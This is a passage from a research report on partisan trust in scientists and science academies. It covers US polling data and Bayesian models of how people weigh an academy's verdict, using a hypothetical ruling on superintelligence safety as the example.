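*Nature*'s endorsement also somewhat lowered Trump supporters' opinion of US scientists who had nothing to do with it. On both questions about US scientists, the drop was about a sixth of the existing gap (0.13 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.17). That is a large effect for one editorial, but it was measured among people who were given information about it in a study. Many Republicans never heard of the endorsement, and the parties had begun to diverge well before 2020. Taking sides can therefore explain only part of the gap.

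An academy can avoid endorsing candidates, and more modest advocacy seems to harm credibility much less. Zhang contrasts the result with a 2017 experiment in which Kotcher and colleagues found that scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility. An academy that reports a finding about risk commits itself to even less than those scientists did.

### The pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, more Republicans than Democrats approved of public health officials' work, by 84% to 74% in Pew surveys cited by Mills and St. Clair. In a later survey, only 35% of Republicans approved, compared with 79% of Democrats. By then scientists had become the public face of decisions to close schools, require masks and mandate vaccines.

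Their critics could point to real failures, such as the botched introduction of tests and the changing advice on masks. Druckman also mentioned in the lecture that children fell further behind in states with more trust in scientists, probably because those states kept their schools closed longer. Epidemiologists could estimate how much closing a school would slow the virus, but their expertise could not determine whether that was worth a lost year of reading.

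Pew has asked several times whether scientists should take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues or should establish the facts and stay out of them. The table, from Tyson and Kennedy, shows the percentage who favored an active role.

| | Jan 2019 | May 2020 | Sep 2022 | Oct 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73 | 75 | 66 | 67 |
| Republicans | 43 | 43 | 29 | 35 |
| Gap (points) | 30 | 32 | 37 | 32 |

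Support for scientists taking part in policy debates fell in both parties, and the gap between the parties was almost the same in 2024 as before the pandemic. Over roughly the same period, the partisan gap in confidence in scientists more than doubled. One possible explanation is that most Republicans had always wanted scientists to keep out of policy, and the pandemic involved scientists in it every day for two years. By 2024, 34% of Republicans thought scientists had too much influence in policy debates and 22% thought they had too little. Among Democrats, the figures were 7% and 61%.

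Republicans doubt scientists' honesty more than their ability. In the same survey, 87% of Republicans called research scientists intelligent, but only 52% called them honest, while 80% of Democrats called them honest. An academy that answered its critics by listing its members' prizes would show their ability but not address doubts about their honesty.

Republicans may have been reacting less to the restrictions than to their own leaders. *Elite Cues and the Rapid Decline of Trust in Science Agencies* (Hamilton and Safford, 2021) links the loss of trust to elite cues, the signals by which politicians and media tell their supporters what to think. Milkoreit and Smith likewise suspect that Trump's changing attitude toward the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set off the decline.

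Some experimental evidence supports this view. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that in October 2020, after more than half a year of restrictions, an endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised people's intention to get vaccinated by 5.5 points, with about the same effect in both parties. An endorsement by Trump lowered intentions by 9 points on average and widened the gap between the parties. So resentment of lockdowns had not yet stopped Republicans from listening to a government scientist. By the following spring, party had become a strong predictor of whether unvaccinated people planned to get the vaccine. The election, the change of president and the first months of the vaccine campaign all happened in between, and the experiments don't show which of them mattered.

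### Whichever party holds the White House

Trust in some institutions depends mostly on who is in charge. In the summer of 2026, AP-NORC (2026) asked 1,036 adults how much they trusted information from federal agencies. The share with at least a moderate amount of trust had risen from 26% to 49% among Republicans since 2024, when Biden was president, and fallen from 72% to 41% among Democrats. These swings are too large to be chance in a poll of this size, but the resulting 8-point Republican lead could be.

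Republicans' confidence in scientists did not rise when Trump returned to office, though one might expect them to trust an academy funded largely by federal contracts more under a Republican president. Mills and St. Clair point out that since the 1970s, Republicans' trust in government has risen and fallen with control of the White House, while their trust in science has not. This counts against the theory, which Mills and St. Clair attribute to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, that conservatives distrust science because they distrust government. If that were the reason, Republicans should have trusted scientists more whenever a Republican was president.

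Vaccines were an exception to the reversal. Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026) reports that about six in ten Republicans, Democrats and independents had little or no trust in federal information about vaccination. Many Republicans evidently did not regain their trust in vaccine advice when their own party began giving it. Democrats lost their trust when the advice changed. One of them, a Maryland woman, said the shifting health recommendations made her doubtful.

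An academy would probably see the same reversal only if people came to think it spoke for the administration. For now the two are at odds, and the president has tried to cut the academy's funds over climate science. But if the academy gave way to that pressure too visibly, it could lose Democrats without winning Republicans, who have shown little sign of trusting scientists more when their party controls the government. Keeping its distance from the White House would protect the academy from a sudden collapse of trust in one party, but it wouldn't close the existing gap between the two.

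### What would follow an academy to a new subject

Of the causes of the partisan gap, the dispute over regulation is the most specific to an issue. A trucking firm owner who distrusts climate scientists because he opposes regulation has no such reason to distrust a panel on asteroids. A ruling on superintelligence would be more likely to provoke this distrust, because it would decide whether companies may build a product. Even then, the parties might not divide as they do on climate, because very conservative people have little trust in research by tech companies.

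Anger about school closures and mandates seems to have spread beyond the scientists involved in pandemic policy. In late 2024, Pew asked about research scientists in general, most of whom had no part in that policy, and nearly half of Republicans still would not call them honest. The belief that scientists are liberals is even less tied to any one subject. An academy can avoid adding to that belief, but Zhang's experiment suggests that the academy would also lose trust because of what a journal did.

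The make-up of the parties would affect trust in an academy on any subject. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the parties clearly differed in the 1970s only in their trust in big companies and labor unions. Now Democrats have more confidence in science, medicine, education and the press, and Republicans have more in the military, organized religion and the Supreme Court. An academy of scientists, most of them professors, would be among the institutions that Democrats trust more. Even on a subject that no politician had yet taken up, it would probably start with less trust among Republicans, though most of them would be willing to hear it out. Fauci could still persuade Republicans in October 2020, when the pandemic was already a partisan issue.

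## What the public knows and thinks of science academies

Pollsters have asked Americans about scientists for fifty years but have rarely asked about academies. In the most direct test, a single question from February 2026, respondents favored the National Academy of Sciences over a government agency by about two to one, although more than half favored neither. Other polls suggest that people who know of the academy mostly like it, but many have never heard of it.

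### The academy against a government agency

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,650 US adults whose conclusion they would be more likely to accept if the NAS and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed on the causes of climate change. Thirty percent chose the NAS, 14% chose the EPA, 20% would accept neither, and 36% were unsure. The margin of error was 3.5 points, so the NAS's lead is too large to be due to chance.

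Among Americans, 30% sided with the academy, 14% sided with a rival agency, and 56% picked no side. The academy's 68% share of those who picked a side (30 ÷ 44) would be a comfortable win if a ruling on superintelligence only had to outweigh a rival agency's opinion. But support from 30% of the public would be far too little if the ruling had to produce the "strong public buy-in" that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for.

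However, 30% is a poor estimate of how many people trust the academy. In the same survey, 73% were confident that the American Medical Association (AMA), the main association of US doctors, gave the public trustworthy health information. Yet only 34% would side with it against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on the safety of a vaccine. Since 60% were also confident in the CDC, at least 33% of respondents must have trusted both (73 + 60 − 100 = 33). Many of them presumably didn't know which to believe if the two disagreed.

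Annenberg's respondents had no option to say they trusted both sides equally. An Axios/Ipsos poll in March 2026 included that option in a comparison of the CDC with the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), a professional association despite its name. According to CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* (2026), 35% had more confidence in the AAP's guidelines, 8% had more confidence in the CDC's, 23% were equally confident in both and 16% were confident in neither. Some of the 36% of Annenberg respondents who were unsure about the NAS and the EPA probably trusted both too.

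The academy's lead may also partly reflect falling confidence in the EPA. Annenberg didn't tell respondents what either body had concluded, so they had to judge by reputation. Confidence in the EPA as a source on how climate change affects health had fallen from 73% in November 2023 to 53% in February 2026. The academy's lead might have been smaller in 2023, but Annenberg has published no earlier result for this question.

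Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Government vs Non-Government Organizations Comparison Items* (2026), the full list of questions and results, has no party breakdown. It also has no question about overall confidence in the NAS, though it has one for each of three medical associations. Annenberg's statement that Americans trust the NAS more than federal health agencies therefore rests on a comparison, about climate change, with an agency that isn't mainly a health agency.

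### What the medical contests add

Annenberg's February survey included two similar comparisons between medical associations and the CDC. The table shows percentages of all respondents, except in the last column, which includes only those who picked a side.

| Contest | Outside body | Agency | Neither | Unsure | Outside body's share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS v. EPA, causes of climate change | 30 | 14 | 20 | 36 | 68 |
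| AMA v. CDC, safety of a vaccine | 34 | 15 | 17 | 34 | 69 |
| AAP v. CDC, hepatitis B vaccine for newborns | 42 | 11 | 16 | 32 | 79 |

The academy did about as well as the doctors' association, which is impressive for a body few people deal with. The pediatricians did best. Two months before the survey, the CDC had stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns, and the pediatricians had kept to the old advice. Parents who sided with them could keep following their own doctor's longstanding advice, whereas an academy ruling on superintelligence would have no familiar advice behind it.

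Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance from AMA than CDC* (2025) comes closest to giving a breakdown by party. It reports on a survey of 1,006 adults in November 2025. The percentages below come from the accompanying results, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Omnibus SSRS* (2025).

| Whose advice on a vaccine's safety? | AMA | CDC | Neither | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
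| Democrats | 43 | 18 | 8 | 30 |
| Independents | 31 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Republicans | 31 | 13 | 32 | 25 |

Among people who chose one of the two bodies, 70% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the AMA. The main difference between the parties was that Republicans were four times as likely to reject both bodies. If the climate question divided people in the same way, the academy led in both parties and many of those who answered "neither" were Republicans. But the parties have argued about climate change for decades, so the academy may have done worse among Republicans than the AMA did.

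Support for the AMA varied more by age than by party. Half of people aged 65 and over would take its advice, compared with 19% of those under 30, who were about as likely to choose the CDC. A long-standing good reputation seems to matter less to younger adults.

### Scientists and the people in charge of them

People also distinguish between an institution's scientists and its leaders. In February 2026, 67% were confident that career scientists at federal health agencies gave the public trustworthy information, but only 43% were confident that the agencies' leaders did. Confidence in the agencies themselves was 60% to 62%. The question about leaders mentioned that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. oversees them, so the 43% partly reflects opinions of Kennedy, in whom 38% were confident.

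This is mildly encouraging for an academy, because the volunteers on a NASEM committee have more in common with career scientists than with political appointees. It also suggests that people who dislike an academy's president might still listen to one of its panels, as long as they know the panel wrote the report.

An August 2026 survey of 1,904 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 61% were confident in the CDC, 61% in the National Institutes of Health and 59% in the Food and Drug Administration. Confidence in all three was between 72% and 74% in September 2024, fell during 2025 and hasn't recovered. Over the same two years, confidence in people's own doctors and nurses hardly changed, from 88% to 87%, so the decline did not extend to everyone with medical training.

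State and local health departments lost trust even though they don't answer to Kennedy. PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* describes a poll by Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation in which trust in state departments fell from about 80% in 2025 to 66%, and trust in local ones from about 82% to 70%. Some people may have blamed them for what happened in Washington. The NAS is private, but it has "National" in its name and takes federal money, so people could easily make the same mistake about it. Annenberg's August results include no figure for the academy, so they can't show whether this summer's fight over its funding changed anyone's opinion.

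### How many people have heard of the academy

YouGov, a polling company, continuously asks Americans whether they have heard of various organizations and whether they like them. The table gives its averages for the last quarter of 2025, as percentages. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Organization | Have heard of it | Like it | Like it, among those who have heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
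| NASA | 97 | 76 | 78 |
| CDC | 94 | 55 | 59 |
| EPA | 89 | 54 | 61 |
| AMA | 83 | 49 | 59 |
| NAS | 68 | 45 | 66 |
| American Association for the Advancement of Science | 50 | 31 | 62 |

About a third of Americans say they have never heard of the National Academy of Sciences (NAS). The share who know what it is must be smaller than the remaining two-thirds, because the name sounds plausible and it is easy to tell a pollster that you've heard of it. None of these polls asked about the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (NASEM), the name that would be on the report.

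Liking an organization is a weak guide to whose verdict people would accept. More people like the EPA than like the NAS, yet far more would accept the NAS's verdict on climate change than the EPA's. Someone might like the EPA for cleaning up a local river and still think an academy knows more about the causes of global warming.

YouGov's undated page *National Academy of Sciences (NAS)* reports that only 4% of people dislike the academy, while 50% have a positive opinion of it, 16% are neutral and 30% haven't heard of it. Even if everyone who dislikes it were Republican, they would make up only about 9% of Republicans, since about 46% of adults are or lean Republican (4 ÷ 46 ≈ 0.09). The ratings may predate the president's threat to cut off the academy's funds, but they show that Republicans' doubts about scientists had not yet turned into widespread dislike of the academy.

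Open questions, which require people to supply a name themselves, are a harder test. In the *January National Survey* (2026), commissioned by Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, only about half of 1,007 adults could name any place that conducts medical or health research. The Mayo Clinic and Pfizer were the most common answers, and none of the 13 answers the group listed was an academy. The question is a bit unfair to academies, which mostly advise rather than run laboratories.

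The same poll found that 83% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. But in Research!America's *Can You Name A Living Scientist?* (2026), only a quarter said they could name a living one, down from a third a year earlier. The most popular answers were Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist and television presenter, Anthony Fauci, and Bill Nye, an engineer who hosted a children's science show. A few people named Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018. Most Americans who trust scientists seem to trust them as a group, with few particular scientists or institutions in mind.

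### Who reads the reports

The academies do have many readers. *Widespread use of National Academies consensus reports by the American public* (Hicks, Zullo and colleagues, 2022) documents 6.6 million US downloads of NASEM reports between 2003 and early 2020. The download page asks people how they will use the report, and the researchers trained a language model to sort 1.6 million of the replies. About half came from people doing research, teaching or studying. Another 18% concerned what the researchers called governance, which includes committee work, and 10% concerned personal use. The readers included hospital chaplains, veterans and science fiction writers.

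These downloads came from about 2.5 million users, or roughly one American adult in a hundred over nearly seventeen years. The users mostly wanted practical help. The most popular reports were a framework for teaching science in schools, with 206,000 downloads, and a report on the future of nursing, with 125,000. The 25 most downloaded reports include some on cannabis, evolution, genetically engineered crops and gun violence, but none on climate change.

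A teacher who plans her lessons around a NASEM report passes its content on to hundreds of children who will never hear the academy's name. This works well for science lessons, where she faces no opposition. But most people would hear about a ruling on superintelligence from journalists and politicians, some of whom would want the ruling to fail.

### Opinions that have yet to form

Many people would therefore first form an opinion of the academy when they heard about its ruling. Until then they could rely only on their opinion of scientists in general, whom Republicans already trust much less than Democrats do. If their party's leaders then praised the academy or called it corrupt, these people would have little else to judge it by.

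It is harder to change people's minds about someone they already know. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of Americans with confidence in Fauci stayed between 54% and 58%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). In late July he refused to answer questions before a Senate committee whose chairman has repeatedly said that Fauci belongs in jail, and the committee voted to hold him in contempt during the August survey. Confidence in him fell from 55% to 50%. That is a modest loss after such a public attack, and some of it may have come from his silence rather than from anything the senators said.

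An institution can lose trust even when almost everyone has heard of it, as the CDC did. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* reported that 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC six years ago, according to KFF, a health policy organization. KFF (2026) found that 43% of Republicans trusted it for information about vaccines in January 2026. The two figures may come from slightly different questions, but the drop is too large for wording alone to explain.

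On November 20, 2025, the CDC changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. When Annenberg surveyed people over the next four days, half didn't know what the website now said, and only 20% got it right. Three quarters of Democrats believed that studies had shown no link, but 56% were still confident in the CDC on vaccine safety. By late January, KFF found that Democrats' trust in the agency's vaccine information had dropped nine points in recent months. An academy's ruling on superintelligence could also take weeks to reach most people, and many of them would first hear about the academy from party leaders during those weeks.

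## How a listener weighs an academy's verdict

Two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same verdict if they disagree about what the academy would have said had the truth been otherwise. Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far each should change her mind.

### The rule

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is safe, and a 70% chance that it isn't, puts the odds of safety at 3 to 7. When she hears a verdict, she should multiply:

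posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are her odds before the verdict and the posterior odds are her odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the verdict is if it is true than if it is false. For a "safe" verdict, it is:

P(says safe | safe) ÷ P(says safe | unsafe)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "if", so the bottom half is the chance that the academy would call the system safe even though it was dangerous. A ratio above 1 makes the listener more confident that the system is safe, a ratio below 1 makes her less confident, and a ratio of 1 leaves her confidence unchanged. If she thinks the academy would say "safe" whatever it found, the ratio is 1, even if the academy is full of Nobel laureates.

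### Three listeners

In an invented example, an academy must declare an AI system safe or unsafe, and three people each initially think there is a 30% chance that it is safe.

The truster thinks the academy would rarely clear a dangerous system. The skeptic thinks it would clear one more often than not, perhaps because AI companies fund much of the field. The hostile listener thinks the academy is more likely to clear a dangerous system than a safe one, perhaps because he believes the companies with the most to hide lobby hardest.

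| | Truster | Skeptic | Hostile listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(says safe \| safe) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| P(says safe \| unsafe) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of a "safe" verdict | 8 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Belief that it is safe: 30% before, then | 77% | 36% | 22% |
| Likelihood ratio of an "unsafe" verdict | 4.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Belief that it is unsafe: 70% before, then | 91% | 82% | 61% |

The truster thinks the academy would condemn 90% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. A "safe" verdict therefore raises her odds that a system is safe from 3:7 to 24:7, a probability of 24/31, or 77%. An "unsafe" verdict multiplies her odds that it is dangerous by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5.

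The three listeners agreed exactly about the system's safety before the verdict, but after the academy says "safe" they are up to 55 points apart. None of them reasoned badly. They already disagreed about the academy, but a poll about the system's safety would not have shown this.

The skeptic suspects the academy of leaning toward "safe", so that verdict moves her only 6 points, while "unsafe" moves her 12. People likewise give a car dealer's advice more weight when he tells them not to buy the car. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* reports two studies in which political sources were more persuasive when their claims went against their own leanings. The paper's Bayesian model predicted this result, which older models based on a source's general reliability or trustworthiness could not.

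The hostile listener moves away from the academy's verdict, whatever it is. Ordinary distrust isn't enough to cause this, because someone who thought the academy knew nothing about AI would give its verdict a likelihood ratio of 1 and stay at 30%. The hostile listener has to think the academy is less accurate than a coin toss.

Even the listener who trusts the academy still thinks there is almost one chance in four that the system is dangerous. If she would accept a risk of only 1%, she would need odds of 99 to 1 that the system is safe, which requires a likelihood ratio of 231. She would have to believe that the academy clears only about one dangerous system in 290. Few people would believe that of any committee, let alone one judging a kind of machine that nobody has built before. So a person could think a "safe" verdict is probably right and still reasonably want the ban to stay.

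More "safe" verdicts would raise the skeptic's confidence slowly. She would need about seven, from separate academies that she suspected equally, to become as confident as the truster is after one. If she thought the same companies had influenced all seven, the later ones would add little to her confidence.

### How a verdict changes trust

A verdict may also change what a listener thinks of the academy. Suppose a fourth person gives even odds that the academy is sound, meaning that it behaves as the truster expects, or captured, meaning that it says "safe" 80% of the time regardless of the facts. She too starts out 30% sure that the system is safe. A "safe" verdict raises that to 43%, but lowers her confidence that the academy is sound from 50% to 28%. An "unsafe" verdict would instead raise her confidence in the academy to 78%.

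She thought the system was probably dangerous, so a sound academy would probably have said so, and a captured one would probably have called it safe. When the academy called it safe, she therefore had a reason to trust it less, and she isn't punishing it for disagreeing with her. The farmer who would have forgiven the committee's consultants if the committee had declared his well water clean may have been reasoning the same way.

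*Scientific Polarization* (2017) applies a similar idea to scientists. In its model, each scientist's new belief is a weighted average of what she would think if a colleague's evidence were real and what she would think if it weren't. She gives less weight to evidence from colleagues whose beliefs differ more from her own, and in one version she ignores colleagues whose beliefs differ too much. If scientists can treat each other's evidence this way, voters who have never met a member of the academy will probably treat its verdict no better.

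### When reasonable people move apart

Psychologists have often treated two people who see the same evidence and move in opposite directions as irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when this is irrational and when it isn't. If two rational people agree on how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and differ only in how plausible they found the hypotheses beforehand, they must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if a third factor also affects the evidence and they disagree about that factor.

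In one illustration, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite. Similarly, two people who hear an academy's verdict on AI may draw opposite conclusions from it if one believes the academy is honest and the other doesn't.

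To check that such cases aren't flukes, the three researchers also simulated pairs of people with randomly chosen beliefs, in situations that had a suitable third factor. The two people's beliefs moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of trials. So people can diverge without reasoning badly, but they usually don't, even in conditions that favor divergence.

Jern and colleagues reinterpreted a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deterred crime and the other finding that it didn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Jern and colleagues show that this could be rational if people assume that most experts disagree with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. Someone who is 80% sure that the death penalty works, but thinks there is only a 20%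 chance that experts agree, can attribute the unwelcome study to bias. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, she ends up about 88% sure, while an opponent who starts at 20% and makes the reverse assumption about experts drops to 12%. They claim only that the results are consistent with this reasoning, not that the people in 1979 actually thought this way.

To control people's assumptions, they ran their own experiment on a subject nobody had feelings about. They asked 417 people online to diagnose a patient who had one of four made-up diseases, two in each of two classes. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, said which class was more likely, and then saw two contradictory test results. In the "polarization" group, one test pointed to the most common disease in the likelier class and the other to a rare disease in the other class, so it made sense to dismiss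 the result for the rare disease and grow more confident in the likelier class. The results should have made people less confident in the "moderation" group and made no difference in the control group.

Some participants also had to say which of the two tests was more likely to be right. Among them, 43% of the polarization group became more confident, compared with 22% of the control group, and 63% of the moderation group became less confident, compared with 39% of the control group. Without that prompt, the most common response in the polarization group was to become less confident, which is the wrong answer, though more people still gained confidence than in the control group. The researchers call this "qualified support", which seems about right, since people respond to the logic but many get it wrong even when they have no stake in the answer.

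### Americans, Australians and the climate

Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, applied this approach to a real dispute. In early 2013 they surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians online and showed a random half a short text and graphic stating that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Everyone answered questions about the climate, their trust in climate scientists and their support for unregulated free markets, which they used as a proxy for political outlook.

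The message raised people's average estimate of the agreement among scientists from 57% to 91%, but had a much smaller effect on whether they accepted that humans were warming the planet. In Australia, acceptance rose most among supporters of free markets, which narrowed the political divide. In the United States, the strongest supporters of free markets were less likely to accept human-caused warming, and trusted climate scientists less, if they had seen the message.

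The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model linking support for free markets, trust in climate scientists, belief in human-caused warming, and belief in a scientific consensus about it. By their estimate, Americans who distrust climate scientists and reject human-caused warming still put the chance that scientists would agree on it at 84%, while Australians with the same views put it at 48%. Cook and Lewandowsky suggest that such Americans expect scientists to fabricate a consensus or fall into groupthink. A more mundane explanation is that many of them had heard by 2013 that most climate scientists agreed.

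The same model gives a likelihood ratio for people who distrust climate scientists. In Australia it is about 1.9 (0.94 ÷ 0.48), so a consensus still counts in favor of warming, roughly as an "unsafe" verdict does for the skeptic. In the United States it is about 0.05 (0.04 ÷ 0.84), which would make a consensus strong evidence against warming. The US figure is unreliable because few people distrust climate scientists but accept what they say about warming, so the survey provides little information about what such people expect.

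The evidence for the American backlash is thin. The study compared people who had seen the message with others who hadn't, not the same people before and after. It tested whether political outlook shaped the message's effect differently in the countries studied. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance for acceptance of warming (p = 0.06) and narrowly reached it for the share of climate trends that people blamed on humans (p = 0.04). Only a small number of strong conservatives moved away from the scientists' view, and the researchers acknowledge that another American experiment had found conservatives moving further toward it than liberals did. The study shows more convincingly that a Bayesian model can reproduce a backlash than that backlashes are common.

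They also leave open whether it is rational to expect a fabricated consensus. Applying Bayes' theorem requires a starting opinion of the source, which the theorem doesn't supply, so someone could follow the rule faithfully from a paranoid starting point.

### Motivated reasoning

The rival explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence, or its source, by whether the conclusion suits them or their side. Suppose an academy declares a system unsafe, and an engineer whose friends all work for AI companies dismisses the panel as biased. The Bayesian explanation is that he already had some reason to suspect the panel. If his reasoning is motivated, he would have trusted the same panel had it declared the system safe.

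Kahan, in *Key Insight*, uses Bayesian terms to describe how people weigh evidence. A person who reasons well works out the likelihood ratio from the quality of the evidence. Someone with confirmation bias bases it on her existing beliefs, giving more weight to whatever fits them. Someone engaged in politically motivated reasoning bases it on her political leanings, so she ends up agreeing with the people she identifies with.

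Kahan's distinction between confirmation bias and political motivation matters most for new issues. Confirmation bias requires an existing belief, and most people presumably have no firm belief about whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Political motivation can divide people without a prior belief, but only once they know which answer their side prefers. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so each side's preferred answer isn't obvious yet.

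People may distrust a source because they want to reject what it says. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models people who want to reach a certain conclusion but also need it to be plausible. Someone who wants to think well of a politician may therefore believe that the newspapers criticizing him are biased. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) cites an experiment by Avtar and Ballyk with a similar result for information that bears on people's self-image. Participants shifted their beliefs about the information's source in the direction that flattered them, especially when the source mattered more for what they should conclude. If people judge academies this way, the skeptic's 0.6 partly reflects a wish to reject the academy's verdict.

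### Why the two are hard to tell apart

Two accounts can explain why Republicans would reject a panel's finding on climate change that Democrats accept. Republicans may have wanted to reject it, or they may have started with different beliefs from Democrats about the climate and the panel and updated them sensibly.

Most experiments don't settle whether political motivation affects how people judge information. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize the two usual designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to all participants but vary whether its conclusion suits their politics. In the other, they give all participants the same information but vary which party endorses it. Either change also affects things other than motivation, such as how well the conclusion fits what participants already believed.

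People who keep their position after seeing evidence against it aren't necessarily refusing to change their minds. Kahan points out that they may have given the evidence some weight, or may have heard it all before, in which case they are correct to give it a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves their belief unchanged.

What people say about a source can also be a poor guide to what they then believe, so people could criticize an academy harshly and still be persuaded by it. In a 1987 study by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease, but they still became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

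Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers on nine political topics, including crime under Obama and the scientific consensus on climate change. For each question, participants gave a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below their figure, and had to guess whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong.

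A Bayesian participant would learn nothing about the source from such a message. She has said that "above" and "below" are equally likely, so the honest source and the lying one were equally likely to send her either message. Yet participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the honest source. The effect was larger among stronger partisans, and it appeared again when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new people. Participants' earlier beliefs can't explain the effect, because Thaler built each message around those beliefs.

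Nine points is a modest effect. If the ratings centered on 50%, the bias multiplies the odds by about 1.2 for a welcome message and divides them by 1.2 for an unwelcome one. For the truster, this bias would lower the ratio of an unwelcome "safe" verdict from 8 to about 6.7, leaving her 74% sure instead of 77%. The skeptic's ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.11, so the verdict would move her by only about 2 points instead of 6. Motives might therefore matter most where trust is already weak. But Thaler's messages came from anonymous sources and changed nothing outside the experiment, and a verdict that threatened someone's job could provoke a stronger bias.

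Careful thinking doesn't seem to make the bias worse, although well-informed partisans often disagree the most. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had 501 Americans rate how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each rating, participants saw "true" or "false", knowing that this would be correct two times in three, and they later rated all the statements again. That accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of 2, which let the researchers calculate what each person should believe after seeing the message. In this study and a second one, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the calculated belief, with little sign that they were more politically biased. A listener weighing an academy's verdict isn't told how accurate it is likely to be and has to estimate this herself, which leaves more room for wishful thinking.

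Some researchers think the question is still open. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that only an experiment that changes people's motives can settle it, and that nobody has yet run a clean one. *Mechanisms of mistrust*, a Bayesian study of how people learn which sources to trust, concedes that motivated reasoning may explain more of people's attitudes outside the laboratory. It also notes that people often learn about a source's reliability from other sources. Someone might, for example, first hear of the academy from a senator attacking it.

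The standard Bayesian account can't explain a listener who becomes surer of a danger whichever verdict he hears. As Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*, the account requires a person's current opinion to match her best estimate of what she will rationally believe later. The hostile listener expects to hear "safe" 54% of the time, which would lower his belief in the danger to 22%, and "unsafe" 46% of the time, which would raise it to 39%. The average is the 30% he started with. If both verdicts made him surer of the danger, the average would be higher than 30%, which would break the rule. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions and argues that predictable polarization can be rational.

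Researchers can look for this pattern by giving opposite verdicts to similar groups of people, but a real academy would issue only one. If millions of people dismissed a "safe" verdict because they thought the panel was captured, nobody could observe whether they would have trusted the same panel to say "unsafe". The academy would have to choose a response without knowing this. Proof of its independence might persuade people who sincerely doubted it, but would do little to persuade those who had too much to lose by accepting the verdict.

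## Experiments on whether expert consensus changes minds

In a 2011 experiment, people's opinion of a distinguished scientist depended heavily on whether his conclusion suited their values. Later researchers instead told people how many scientists agreed on a claim. People of all political leanings then moved toward the scientists' view, but usually not very far.

### One scientist with two opinions

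Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked about 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend planned to read a book on a disputed risk and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy expert. The books covered climate change, the disposal of nuclear waste, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The three fictional authors each had a doctorate from one leading university, a professorship at another, and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Each author's credentials stayed the same, but some participants read an excerpt in which he called the risk high and others read one in which he called it low.

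The researchers grouped participants by their values, not their party. When the climate author said global warming was an established danger, people with individualistic values, who tend to value commerce and industry, were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to call him an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to call him one. Participants' opinions of the other two authors also split along these lines.

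Academy membership evidently did little to stop readers from discounting an author whose conclusion they disliked. Kahan and his co-authors think such discounting also leads people to disagree about what most scientists believe. Someone who counts scientists as experts only when they agree with her will, after years of reading the news, sincerely remember most experts as agreeing with her. If an academy then announced a consensus against her view, she could think of many "experts" who didn't share it.

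But the researchers asked only what people thought of the author, not whether he had changed their minds about the risk. Those answers can differ, as when the coffee drinkers in Kunda's study criticized the research but worried anyway. Egalitarians also had a legitimate reason to doubt the author who called the climate evidence unsettled, since very few climate scientists would have agreed with him.

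### Telling people that 97% agree

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues are more optimistic about consensus. In their "gateway belief model", a consensus message could change opinions in stages. A woman who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet first raises her estimate of how many agree. She then becomes somewhat more likely to believe it herself and to worry about it, which makes her slightly more supportive of action. The effect should shrink at each stage, because the message contains only scientists' conclusions about warming and no argument for action.

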